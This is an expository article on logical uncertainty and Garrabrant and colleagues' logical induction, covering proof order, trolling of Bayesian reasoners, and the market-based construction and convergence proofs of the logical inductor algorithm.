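# Logical induction, trolls and the order of proofs

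## What is uncertainty about mathematics, and what is a proof order?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from axioms one already accepts. Someone who accepts the ordinary axioms of arithmetic may still not know whether a particular 200-digit number is prime, or whether a slow program ever halts. They would have to calculate or find a proof, because they could not learn the answer by observing the world. Standard probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty badly, although it handles uncertainty about the world well. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial repair called a logical inductor, a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as theorems arrive. A reasoner who sees only true theorems can still form bad beliefs if the theorems arrive in an unlucky or malicious order,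 and how much damage an order can do depends on how the reasoner revises its beliefs.

### A digit nobody has computed

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking which digit of π is in position 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody knows. The record computation reached 314 trillion digits, or 3.14 × 10¹⁴ (Guinness World Records, *Pi-high computing achievement*, 2026). Most people would give each of the ten possible answers a probability of about 1/10. That seems sensible, even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run.

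Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7. The laws of probability rule out any probability for φ strictly between 0 and 1. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B is true whenever A is. Suppose φ is true. Then it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so, given those axioms, "1+1=2" implies φ. That means φ must be at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1. If φ is false, then by the same reasoning it implies "1+1=3", so its probability must be 0. The laws therefore require a probability of 1 or 0, but the reasoner doesn't know which. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument about the 87,653rd digit, and they trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

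They separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows the program may be unsure of the output because a hidden coin toss set the input. Bayes' theorem covers that case: look at the coin, then update. But the observer may also be unsure because the program calculates something about a far digit of π and they have not worked it out. Thinking harder should change their beliefs here, and a probability distribution that obeys all the laws has no room for the change, since it already has every logical consequence built in. (Philosophers call this logical omniscience.)

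The usual defence of the laws of probability is the "Dutch book" argument, in which a bookie sells a reasoner who breaks the laws a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. This defence does not help here because, as Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, when the bets are on sentences of logic the bookie needs only to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A reasoner would have to know every logical fact to avoid all such bets.

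One natural response is to enforce Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a form of this in 1967, and Paul Christiano proposed another in 2014. This rule leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, and it makes what a reasoner must believe on a given day depend on which proofs exist by that day.

### Why no program can get all the theorems right today

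We fix a theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and assume that it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A *theorem* is a sentence that the theory proves, and a *refutable* sentence is one whose negation it proves. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* presents Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any reasonable consistent system also has *undecidable* sentences, ones it neither proves nor refutes. A long enough calculation would settle the claim about the digit of π, so that claim is already either a theorem or refutable, even though nobody has done the calculation.

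No program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem. A stronger fact, which matters more here, is that no program can always answer, with "yes" on every theorem and "no" on every refutable sentence, even if it may answer either way on the undecidable ones. Logicians say that the theorems and the refutable sentences are *recursively inseparable*.

The short reason comes from a puzzle about programs that Scott Aaronson describes in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* and calls the consistent guessing problem. The input is a program M. If M accepts, the solver must accept; if M rejects, it must reject; if M runs forever, it may do either but must stop. Suppose a program G solves this problem. Build a program Q that takes the description of any program M, uses G to guess what M does when run on its own description, and then does the opposite. Q always stops, because G does.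 Now run Q on its own description. If Q accepts, G must have guessed "accept", so Q rejects. If Q rejects, G must have guessed "reject", so Q accepts. Both cases are contradictory, so G cannot exist. Kleene's 1967 textbook has much the same argument, as a reader pointed out to Aaronson.

A program that separated theorems from refutable sentences would do G's job when given the sentence "M accepts". If M accepts, the record of its finite run amounts to a proof of the sentence, and if M rejects, the record amounts to a refutation. If M does neither, any answer will do. Jessica Taylor proves in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* that consistent guessing is strictly easier than deciding which programs halt, so separating theorems from refutable sentences is also easier, though still impossible for any program.

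This bears directly on probabilities. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability over all truth assignments consistent with the theory. In Yuan's version there are three rules, on top of giving the theory's axioms probability 1:

- a tautology has probability 1;
- equivalent sentences have equal probability;
- Pr(φ) = Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ).

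Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment is equivalent to a probability distribution over models of the theory, where Pr(φ) is the probability that φ holds in a randomly drawn model. Every model of PA satisfies every theorem of PA, so a coherent assignment must give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. Only the probabilities of undecidable sentences can vary.

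But then a computable coherent assignment would give us a separating program, which would compute the probability of a sentence and answer "yes" if it exceeds one half. No such program exists, so no computable assignment is coherent with PA. Abram Demski makes the same point in *All mathematicians are trollable*, adding that the requirement to give theorems 1 and refutable sentences 0 alone rules out computability. On every finite day, a reasoner that runs on a computer, however fast, fails to recognise some consequences of what it accepts.

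Computable assignments can still achieve two weaker aims. A sequence of them can have a coherent limit, since the limit need not be computable. On any single day, a computable assignment can also respect the Boolean connectives "and", "or" and "not", because checking those takes only finite truth tables.

### Deductive processes and plausible worlds

A reasoner that learns theorems over time needs a source of them. Garrabrant and colleagues model this source as a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains the sentences proved by day n. They suggest thinking of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. Entries are never removed, and there may be many days when none are added.

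The worlds a reasoner can rule out on day n depend on Dₙ. A *world* is any way of marking sentences true or false, where each equation and each sentence that begins with "for all" or "there exists" is treated as a single unit whose internal structure is ignored. A world is *plausible* on day n if it respects the Boolean connectives and makes everything in Dₙ true. Plausible worlds can be badly wrong about arithmetic. Early on, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7 in some of them and 8 in others, and in some it is both, until the process supplies a sentence that excludes this. The process must supply even the rules of logic for "for all" as sentences, because those rules depend on the structure inside the units.

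A deductive process is *complete* for a theory if the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly the worlds consistent with the theory. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Many other processes are also complete for PA. One could hold back a chosen family of theorems until a thousand days after their proofs would have fitted, or prove theorems in a sequence that no mathematician would choose. Completeness constrains only what a process eventually reveals, not when it does so. The *proof order* is the sequence in which a process reveals a theory's theorems, together with the pace.

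### One small theory in two orders

A theory with three sealed units, u, s and t, is small enough to follow by hand. Its axioms make s and t true and leave u undecidable. Four of its theorems are:

- if u, then s;
- if u, then t;
- if not u, then s;
- if not u, then t.

None of these has any real bearing on u, since each holds because s and t do. Before any proofs, there are eight possible worlds. Each world's three-digit label gives the values of u, s and t in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In world 101, for example, u is true, s is false and t is true. One theorem is proved each day.

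| Day | First order adds | Plausible worlds | u true in | Second order adds | Plausible worlds | u true in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | all eight | 4 of 8 | nothing | all eight | 4 of 8 |
| 1 | if u, then s | 111, 110, 011, 010, 001, 000 | 2 of 6 | if not u, then s | 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | if u, then t | 111, 011, 010, 001, 000 | 1 of 5 | if not u, then t | 111, 110, 101, 100, 011 | 4 of 5 |
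| 3 | if not u, then s | 111, 011, 010 | 1 of 3 | if u, then s | 111, 110, 011 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | if not u, then t | 111, 011 | 1 of 2 | if u, then t | 111, 011 | 1 of 2 |

Both orders end with the same two worlds. Neither process ever lists s or t as a sentence, but after day 4 every plausible world makes s and t true. Completeness requires only this, so both processes are complete for the theory.

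Suppose a reasoner starts by giving the eight worlds equal weight, then strikes out each world as it becomes impossible and rescales the rest. This is Bayesian conditioning, the standard way to update, in which the new probability of u after learning a theorem is Pr(u and the theorem) divided by Pr(the theorem). The reasoner's probability for u falls from 1/2 to 1/5 and then climbs back under the first order, but rises to 4/5 and then falls back under the second. So on day 2, two reasoners who began with the same beliefs, use the same method and have seen only true theorems disagree about u by a factor of four.

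The table shows the mechanism. A theorem of the form "if u, then something" can only remove worlds where u is true, so a run of them lowers the probability of u, and a run of "if not u" theorems raises it. If each "if u" theorem comes just before its "if not u" partner, the probability only alternates between 1/3 and 1/2. The pace of the proofs also matters. If the process stalled for a million days after two theorems of the same kind, the reasoner's probability would stay at 1/5 or 4/5 all that time.

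### What "does order matter?" can mean

The question covers at least four different worries, and a method of reasoning can be safe from one and exposed to another.

Beliefs have to settle in the toy theory, because there is nothing left to learn after the fourth theorem. In arithmetic they might never settle, because there are infinitely many theorems. An endless supply of "if u" and "if not u" theorems could in principle keep a probability moving forever, and *All mathematicians are trollable* proves that this can happen to a wide class of Bayesian reasoners.

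The probabilities might settle on different values under different orders. If the limit is coherent, this cannot happen for theorems or refutable sentences, because coherence requires probability 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. It could still happen for undecidable sentences. The conditioning reasoner above ends at 1/2 under either order because conditioning on finitely many theorems leaves the same worlds with the same relative weights, whatever the order. This does not automatically hold for infinitely many theorems or for other ways of updating.

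The size of the swings along the way is also a problem. Demski points out that the same manipulation works on many sentences that the process later proves or refutes, not only on undecidable ones, where it may not much matter what anyone believes. A reasoner can therefore be almost certain of something false right up until the process refutes it. This can happen without an adversary, and Demski worries more about mathematicians who mislead themselves through their choice of what to prove next.

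Finally, proof order might affect how early a reasoner picks up patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs. Running the program eventually proves the claim for each input. After enough cases, a good reasoner should notice the pattern and expect the next output to fit it, long before the run finishes. Good behaviour in the limit does not guarantee this. A reasoner could give probability 1 both to "the output on input 7 is 0" and to "the output on input 7 is 1" until the run ends, then correct itself, without affecting its limit.

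A crude method shows how different these worries are. It gives every sentence probability 0 and switches it to 1 when its proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this reasoner as an easy way to end up with probability 1 on exactly the theorems. Its beliefs settle on the same values whatever the proof order, and no sentence's probability changes more than once. But it never expects a theorem before seeing the proof, and it gives an undecidable sentence and its negation probability 0 each, which is incoherent even in the limit. Immunity to proof order is therefore easy to achieve on its own, but hard to combine with coherent limits and early learning.

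The known results on *trolling*, which means steering a reasoner's beliefs by choosing which true theorems to show it next, concern Bayesian conditioning. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski describes his result as covering any computable probability distribution over logic that updates on proofs "in a Bayesian way", at least in the two versions he worked out. A logical inductor is also computable, but instead of conditioning a fixed starting distribution on each new theorem, it sets its probabilities afresh each day by a rule about betting. The trolling theorems therefore don't apply to it directly, but it could still be vulnerable to trolling. Settling whether it is requires separate arguments that start from the betting rule.

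## How does a logical inductor set its probabilities?

A logical inductor's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Each day, the inductor sets a price at which traders can buy or sell shares of φ. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Garrabrant and colleagues define a *market* as any computable sequence of daily price lists in which every price is a rational number between 0 and 1. A market can therefore have terrible prices, such as 3 cents for "1+1=2" forever. A logical inductor has to meet a further condition, roughly that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money from it at limited risk.

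### Traders

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n lists sentences to buy or sell and gives the number of shares of each as a formula in the prices rather than a fixed number. The formulas may use prices from day n or earlier, along with rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by a quantity that never falls below 1. For example, one strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares of each equal to the difference in price. It profits from the inconsistency in the prices whether or not φ is true.

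Each strategy also includes a record of cash. Buying three shares of φ at 40 cents and selling two shares of ψ at 30 cents costs $1.20 − $0.60, or 60 cents. At the market's prices, every trade is worth exactly what it costs, so a trader can profit only if the prices were wrong.

A trader is efficiently computable if a program can output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program's only input is n, so it doesn't receive the deductive process. It doesn't need the prices either, because it outputs the strategy as a formula and the prices are substituted in later. If a strategy depends on whether some sentence has a proof, the program has to determine that itself within the time limit.

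### Why the formulas must be continuous

All the permitted operations are continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly. This restriction deals with a circularity, since the prices on day n must account for what traders will do that day, and what they do depends on those prices.

Let χ be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A theory that can describe computations can express sentences like this, by the same technique Gödel used. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At a price of 30 cents, χ is true, so the share pays $1 and the trader gains 70 cents. At 60 cents, χ is false, and the trader keeps the 60 cents from selling a worthless share. At exactly 50 cents, χ is also false, and the trader gains 50 cents. The trader therefore gains at least 50 cents at any price. With a new sentence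 of this kind every day, the trader would get rich.

A continuous trader cannot do this. If it buys a share at 40 cents and sells one at 60 cents, there must be a price in between at which it trades nothing and so gains nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as letting traders see prices only to finite precision. They prove that, over a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's price approaches the threshold named in the sentence. It approaches 50 cents here, and would approach 80 cents for "my price today is below 80 cents".

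### What counts as exploitation

To value a trader's holdings in a world W, count the cash and add $1 for each share whose sentence W makes true. (Shares sold count as negative.) Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the result after n days. On day n the reasoner cannot tell which plausible world is the right one, so the definition uses all of them. A trader *exploits* a market, relative to a deductive process, if the set of values

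W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share every day. The process lists the sentence on day 100, and nothing before then settles it. After 99 days the trader has spent $49.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. On day 100 those worlds stop being plausible, and the trader holds shares worth $100 that cost $50. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead in every plausible world. The trader's net worth in plausible worlds never drops below −$49.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

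This trader exploits the market however late the proof arrives. If the process listed the sentence only on day 1,000,000, the lowest value would be −$499,999.50, which is a much larger loss but still a lower bound. If the process never settled the sentence, the possible loss would grow without limit and the trader would not exploit the market.

The second example from Garrabrant and colleagues involves shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but cannot prove either sentence alone. Both must be undecidable, because refuting one would prove the other. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither φ nor ψ has been proved. If the market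 keeps selling at those prices, the trader exploits it.

A trader with limited losses exploits the market if the value of its holdings grows without limit in at least some of the plausible worlds, even if a profit isn't guaranteed. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence halves each day, from 50 cents to 25 to 12.5, and a trader buys one share a day. It never spends more than $1 in total, and its holdings grow forever in the worlds where the sentence is true, so it exploits the market. A finite profit doesn't count as exploitation, however large or certain it is.

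Using worlds also brings ordinary logic into the market. One share of φ and one share of "not φ" are together worth exactly $1 in every plausible world, so a trader can exploit prices that persistently fail to add up to $1. According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the theory reached the same result with special exchange rules. These let a trader swap a fifth of a share in each sentence for 20 cents. If the shares cost 50 and 45 cents, the trader could buy the two fifths for 19 cents and gain a cent.

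### The criterion and the existence theorem

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D. Such a market is a logical inductor over D.

No limited reasoner can meet the demand that no bookie can make a Dutch book against it. The logical induction criterion is weaker. A reasoner fails it only if a bookie that is an efficient program can keep winning without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor may lose money to a better-informed bookie, as long as the losses eventually stop growing.

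Limiting traders to polynomial time is convenient but not essential. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same construction works with linear-time traders, although the resulting market's prices would not reflect patterns that only slower traders can find.

The main theorem of "Logical Induction" is that for any deductive process D, there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion relative to D. The theorem holds even if the process proves easy theorems last, stalls for a million days, releases theorems in the order most likely to mislead, or leaves out part of the theory. The process may even be inconsistent, though the criterion is then trivial, because no plausible worlds remain in which a trader could keep growing richer.

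The prices the theorem promises depend on the deductive process D. The algorithm, LIA, is the same for every D and takes D as its input. Given a program that lists the theorems of PA, LIA produces prices for arithmetic, and given one for set theory, it produces prices for set theory. LIA has three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

### MarketMaker

MarketMaker deals with a single trader. Each day it takes the trader's strategy and all earlier prices, and searches for new prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing in any world.

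The proof that such prices exist starts from a rule for adjusting them. If the trader buys a sentence at a trial price, raise the price. If it sells, lower the price. The rule in the paper simply adds the size of the order to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + number of shares of φ ordered)).

The rule works even though it adds shares to dollars, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit looks odd. The day's strategy mentions finitely many sentences, so a list of prices for them is a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The rule maps each point of the cube to a point in the same cube, and it is continuous because the strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself sends at least one point to itself.

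At a fixed point the rule changes no price. If the trader still buys φ there, its price must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. If the trader still sells φ, its price must already be $0. Buying at $1 or selling at $0 cannot make money in any world, and neither can leaving a sentence untraded, so the day's trade as a whole cannot make money.

The exact fixed point may include irrational numbers, which a price list cannot contain. MarketMaker therefore searches through all finite lists of rational prices and stops at the first one where the trade on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Continuity ensures that some list close to the fixed point meets this condition, and each check takes finite time because only the sentences in the strategy matter. Sentences outside the strategy get a price of zero that day. The trader's total gain over all days never exceeds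 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

### One price for one sentence

On day 3, for example, a trader might order 1.4 − 2p shares of φ when the price is p dollars. This trader buys below 70 cents, sells above 70 cents and does nothing at 70 cents. The adjustment rule changes the price from p to 1.4 − p, limited to the range from 0 to 1, so 70 cents is the only price it leaves unchanged.

Applying the rule repeatedly won't necessarily find that price. Starting from 50 cents, the price alternates between 90 and 50 cents forever. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of reader's notes on the proof, IssaRice runs into a similar loop when moving the price by a fixed step, and suggests making the step depend on the size of the order. This leads to the paper's rule, which can still loop, as the example shows. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to reach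 it, so MarketMaker has to search.

On day 3 the largest gain allowed is 2⁻³ dollars, or 12.5 cents. The paper leaves open the sequence in which MarketMaker tries the candidates. If it tries fractions with small denominators first, the search goes like this:

| Price tried | Order | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buy 1.40 shares | $1.40 | $0 | reject |
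| 1 | sell 0.60 shares | $0 | $0.60 | reject |
| 1/2 | buy 0.40 shares | $0.20 | −$0.20 | reject |
| 1/3 | buy 0.73 shares | $0.49 | −$0.24 | reject |
| 2/3 | buy 0.07 shares | $0.02 | −$0.04 | accept |

The day's price is 2/3, about 67 cents. If the trader placed the same order on day 10, the limit would be about a tenth of a cent, so MarketMaker would reject 2/3, and the first fraction to pass would be 7/10.

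With only one trader, the price reflects little more than that trader's opinion. If the trader instead orders 2 − p shares, it buys at least one share at any price, and the only fixed point is $1. MarketMaker then prices φ near $1 even if φ is false and the trader is overpaying. MarketMaker doesn't use proofs, and its guarantee covers every world, including those the deductive process has already ruled out. For prices to respond to what is true, good traders need more influence than bad ones, and the other two parts of LIA provide this.

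### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a whole number of dollars b, and produces a copy of the trader that cannot lose more than b in any plausible world. IssaRice illustrates the idea with someone who has $10. Alice says this person is about to lose $30, Bob says $50, and one of them is right. Scaling the bet down to a fifth keeps the loss within $10 either way, since the person then loses $6 if Alice is right and $10 if Bob is.

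Budgeter does the same with plausible worlds in place of Alice and Bob. For each world W plausible on day n, it compares two amounts:

- the money available, which is b plus the value in W of everything the trader bought and sold before day n;
- the loss that day n's trade would make in W.

Budgeter leaves the trade unchanged if the loss would not exceed the money available in any plausible world. Otherwise, it multiplies the whole trade by the smallest ratio of money available to loss across those worlds. The loss depends on prices that have not been set yet, so the multiplier, like the trade itself, must be a formula in those prices. The permitted operations can express this formula, and the scaled trade is still a continuous strategy.

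The budgeted copy also stops trading for good if the original trader's holdings were worth −b or less in some world that was plausible on an earlier day, even if later theorems rule that world out.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Budgeter doesn't change the trades of a trader whose holdings stay above −b in every plausible world, and that a budgeted copy's holdings never fall below −b in any plausible world. They also prove that if a trader exploits the market, so does its budgeted copy for some budget b, because an exploiting trader's losses are bounded by definition and a large enough budget covers them.

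The budget a trader needs depends partly on when the proofs arrive. The trader that buys "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents needs $50 if the proof arrives on day 100, and $500 if it arrives on day 1,000. A trader that buys a single share and waits for the proof before buying more would need only $1 in either case.

### TradingFirm

LIA has to resist every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many. TradingFirm combines them all into one trader, so MarketMaker still responds to a single strategy each day.

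TradingFirm first needs a list that contains every efficient trader at least once. There is no general test for whether a program is efficient, so TradingFirm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and each pair defines a trader. On day n it runs the trader's program on input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in time, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise the trader makes no trade that day. Trader number k starts on day k, so only the first n traders are active on day n.

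TradingFirm then takes every trader k with every budget b, and gives that copy a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The day's combined trade is the sum over all k and b:

TradingFirm's trade = Σₖ Σᵦ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (trader k with budget b).

The weights add up to 1. The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but once the budget exceeds the most the trader could have lost by day n, all copies with larger budgets place the same order. TradingFirm can add up their weights in one step, which makes the calculation finite.

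The weights also limit how much the bad traders can cost the firm. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so its weighted loss is at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The total over all k and b is at most $2. If some efficient trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted copies does too. The firm is worth at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times that copy's value, minus $2. The first term grows without limit in the relevant worlds, so the firm also exploits the market.

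The full algorithm fits on one line. On each day n,

LIAₙ = MarketMaker(TradingFirm's strategy for day n, all earlier prices).

MarketMaker prevents the firm from ever getting more than $1 ahead in any world, so the firm does not exploit LIA. If an efficient trader exploited LIA, the firm would too. Therefore no efficient trader exploits LIA, which makes it a logical inductor.

These bounds also limit how much each copy can make. Since the firm's value stays at or below $1 and the other copies cost it at most $2, trader k with budget b can never be worth more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars in a plausible world. For trader 10 with a budget of $1, the ceiling is $6,144, and traders further down the list have far higher ceilings. The formula is the same for every deductive process, so releasing the theorems in a worse order cannot raise the ceiling for a given trader and budget. It can, however, make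 a trader need a larger budget, as with the daily buyer of "1+1=2".

### How a theorem reaches a price

Of the three parts, only Budgeter uses the deductive process. MarketMaker doesn't use it, and TradingFirm only passes it to Budgeter. On day n, Budgeter uses the sets D₁ to Dₙ₋₁ to check whether the trader has already exceeded its budget, and Dₙ to work out how much the new trade could lose. It uses no later sets, so the prices on day n depend only on what the process has proved by then. If two deductive processes are identical for the first 100 days, LIA gives identical prices for those days, even if the processes differ afterwards.

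Some programs on TradingFirm's list run their own theorem provers, and one of these may prove a sentence before the deductive process lists it. Its bets can then move the sentence's price early, but Budgeter counts those bets as risky until the process rules out the worlds where they lose.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe what LIA receives from the process as a series of statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", where the numbers stand for units whose content LIA never examines. When φ arrives as a theorem, it removes the worlds where φ is false, which changes how much each trader can afford to bet. No rule sets the price of φ to $1, whereas Bayesian conditioning gives φ probability 1 at once. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that LIA's way of updating beliefs is not very transparent. A market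 with just two traders makes it easier to follow.

Suppose that every day, at a price of p dollars, a bull orders 8(1 − p) shares of φ and a bear sells 8p shares. The two have equal weight and a budget of $3 each. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that MarketMaker finds the exact fixed point instead of a close approximation.

| Day | Has the process proved φ? | Bull buys | Bear sells | Price of φ |
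|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 4 shares | 4 shares | 50 cents |
| 2 | no | 2 shares | 2 shares | 50 cents |
| 2 | yes, on day 2 | 2.8 shares | 2.8 shares | 65 cents |
| 3 | yes, on day 2 | nothing | nothing | $1 |

On day 1 the orders balance at 50 cents. The bull loses $2 in worlds where φ is false, and the bear loses $2 in worlds where φ is true. If there is still no proof on day 2, each has $1 left in the worlds where it loses and would risk another $2, so Budgeter halves both orders and the price stays at 50 cents.

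If the proof arrives on day 2, it rules out the worlds in which the bull loses money, so the bull can place its full order. The bear still has only $1 to lose. At 50 cents the bull would buy four shares and the bear would sell two, so the price has to rise until the orders match, at 1 − 1/√8, or about 65 cents. By the end of the day the bear has lost its whole $3. On day 3 only the bull is left, and the price goes to $1.

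If the proof arrives a day later, on day 3, each trader's full orders would already have lost $4 in a world that was plausible on day 2. That exceeds the $3 budget, so Budgeter stops both from trading from day 3 onwards, even though the bull was right about φ. In LIA, the bull's strategy can still trade, because TradingFirm also holds copies of the bull with budgets of $5, $50 and $500, though each extra dollar of budget halves a copy's weight.

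## Why do a logical inductor's beliefs converge?

The price of a sentence in a logical inductor can rise and fall many times as traders gain and lose influence. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every sentence φ, whether provable, refutable or undecidable, the daily prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), … approach a single number, written P∞(φ). Their proof describes a trader that would get rich if the price of φ kept swinging by a fixed amount forever. The proof relies only on the logical induction criterion, so it covers every logical inductor, not just LIA.

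### Buying low and selling high

Suppose the price of φ has no limit. Since it stays between 0 and 1, it must keep returning close to at least two values, say 0.35 and 0.70. For any band between those values, such as 0.40 to 0.60, the price is below the band on infinitely many days and above it on infinitely many others.

A trader waits until the price drops below 40 cents and buys one share. It then waits until the price rises above 60 cents, sells the share, and starts over. Each cycle earns more than 20 cents. This profit doesn't depend on whether φ is true, because the trader has sold the share by the end of each cycle.

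The trader's largest possible loss is in the first cycle, when it has spent up to 40 cents on a share that may be worthless. After two cycles it has at least 40 cents in cash, enough to pay for any later share, so it can never be in debt again. Its net worth therefore never falls below −$0.40 in any plausible world, and it grows without limit. The criterion forbids such exploitation, so the price must converge.

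The trader doesn't have to predict the swings, because it only reacts to them, using two price thresholds written into its program. There is one such trader for every sentence and every pair of rational thresholds, and a logical inductor must not be exploitable by any of them, so nobody needs to know in advance which thresholds a price would cross. The swings can also be arbitrarily slow. If one took a day, the next a thousand days and the next a million, the trader would still earn its 20 cents each time, and the definition of exploitation includes no deadline or interest charges.

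A price can converge even if it changes every day forever. For example, a price could be 1/(2n) dollars above 50 cents on every even day n, and the same amount below on every odd day. It would converge to 50 cents because it would cross any given band only finitely often.

### A legal version of the trader

The trader above breaks the market's rule that strategies must be continuous, since it buys a whole share at 39.9 cents and nothing at 40.1. Garrabrant and colleagues replace each sharp threshold with a signal that rises steadily from 0 to 1. With a band from 40 to 60 cents, the buy signal is 1 at 40 cents or less, 0 at 45 cents or more, and changes linearly in between. The sell signal is 0 up to 55 cents and rises to 1 at 60. The permitted operations can express both signals. For instance, the buy signal is 20 × (0.45 − price), with the price in dollars and the result limited to between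 0 and 1.

A continuous trader buys in fractions over several days, which creates a second problem. Suppose it bought more on every day the price was low and sold everything once the price was high. If the periods of low prices grew longer, it might buy 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000. Buying at 40 cents and selling at 60, it would earn $2, then $20, then $200. But it would have only $2 in hand when it spent $40 on the second batch, and $22 when it spent $400 on the third. In worlds where φ is false, its net worth would dip to −$4, then −$38, then −$378. If such worlds stayed plausible and the batches kept growing, its net worth in them would have no lower bound, so the trader would not be exploiting the market even though it made a profit on every batch.

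The legal trader avoids this by never holding more than one share. If it held H shares at the end of the previous day, its order is

shares bought today = (1 − H) × buy signal − H × sell signal.

A negative result means a sale. The trader can buy at most what it lacks of a full share and can sell at most what it has. One swing might look like this:

| Day | Price | Signal | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
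|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 cents | buy, 0.4 | buys 0.4 | 0.4 | −17.2 cents |
| 3 | 38 cents | buy, 1 | buys 0.6 | 1 | −40 cents |
| 4 | 50 cents | none | nothing | 1 | −40 cents |
| 5 | 57 cents | sell, 0.4 | sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −17.2 cents |
| 6 | 62 cents | sell, 1 | sells 0.6 | 0 | +20 cents |

To see that the profits add up over any sequence of prices, compare every trade with the middle of the band, 50 cents. The trader buys only below 45 cents and sells only above 55, so each share it trades, in either direction, is at least 5 cents better than a trade at 50. On any day, therefore,

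cash ≥ $0.05 × (all shares traded so far) − $0.50 × (shares held now).

The trader holds exactly one share whenever the price is below 40 cents and none whenever it is above 60 cents. If both happen infinitely often, the number of shares traded grows without limit. The guaranteed profit is now 10 cents a swing instead of 20, but the trader's cash still grows without limit. Its debt never exceeds 45 cents. The shares it holds can only add to its net worth, which therefore goes to infinity in every world.

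The trader must also be efficiently computable, although its order today depends on all its earlier orders. On day n it therefore writes out the whole history as formulas, listing the same three equations for each earlier day and leaving the old prices as symbols. The list grows only in proportion to n.

### Why the limit is coherent

The limits could exist and still make no sense together. A market that priced every sentence at 50 cents forever would converge, but its limit would give "1+1=2" a probability of one half. The second theorem, limit coherence, rules this out by showing that P∞ is a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. By Gaifman's work, it is enough to check three conditions:

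- if the theory proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1;
- if the theory refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0;
- if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

Suppose the first condition fails because φ is a theorem and its price settles at 90 cents. From some day on, the price stays below 95 cents and φ is true in every plausible world. A trader that waits until that day and then buys one share every day gains at least 5 cents a day in every plausible world without ever risking anything, so it exploits the market.

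The second of those days exists because the deductive process is complete, so it eventually excludes every world in which φ is false. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, finitely many of its sentences are enough to exclude all those worlds, and these sentences have all appeared by some finite day. The trader has no general method for working out when to start, but it doesn't need one, because the starting day is a fixed number and one of the infinitely many possible programs contains it.

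If a refutable sentence settled at 10 cents, a trader could wait in the same way and then sell one share every day for more than 5 cents. Once the sentence is false in every plausible world, the trader owes nothing on those shares.

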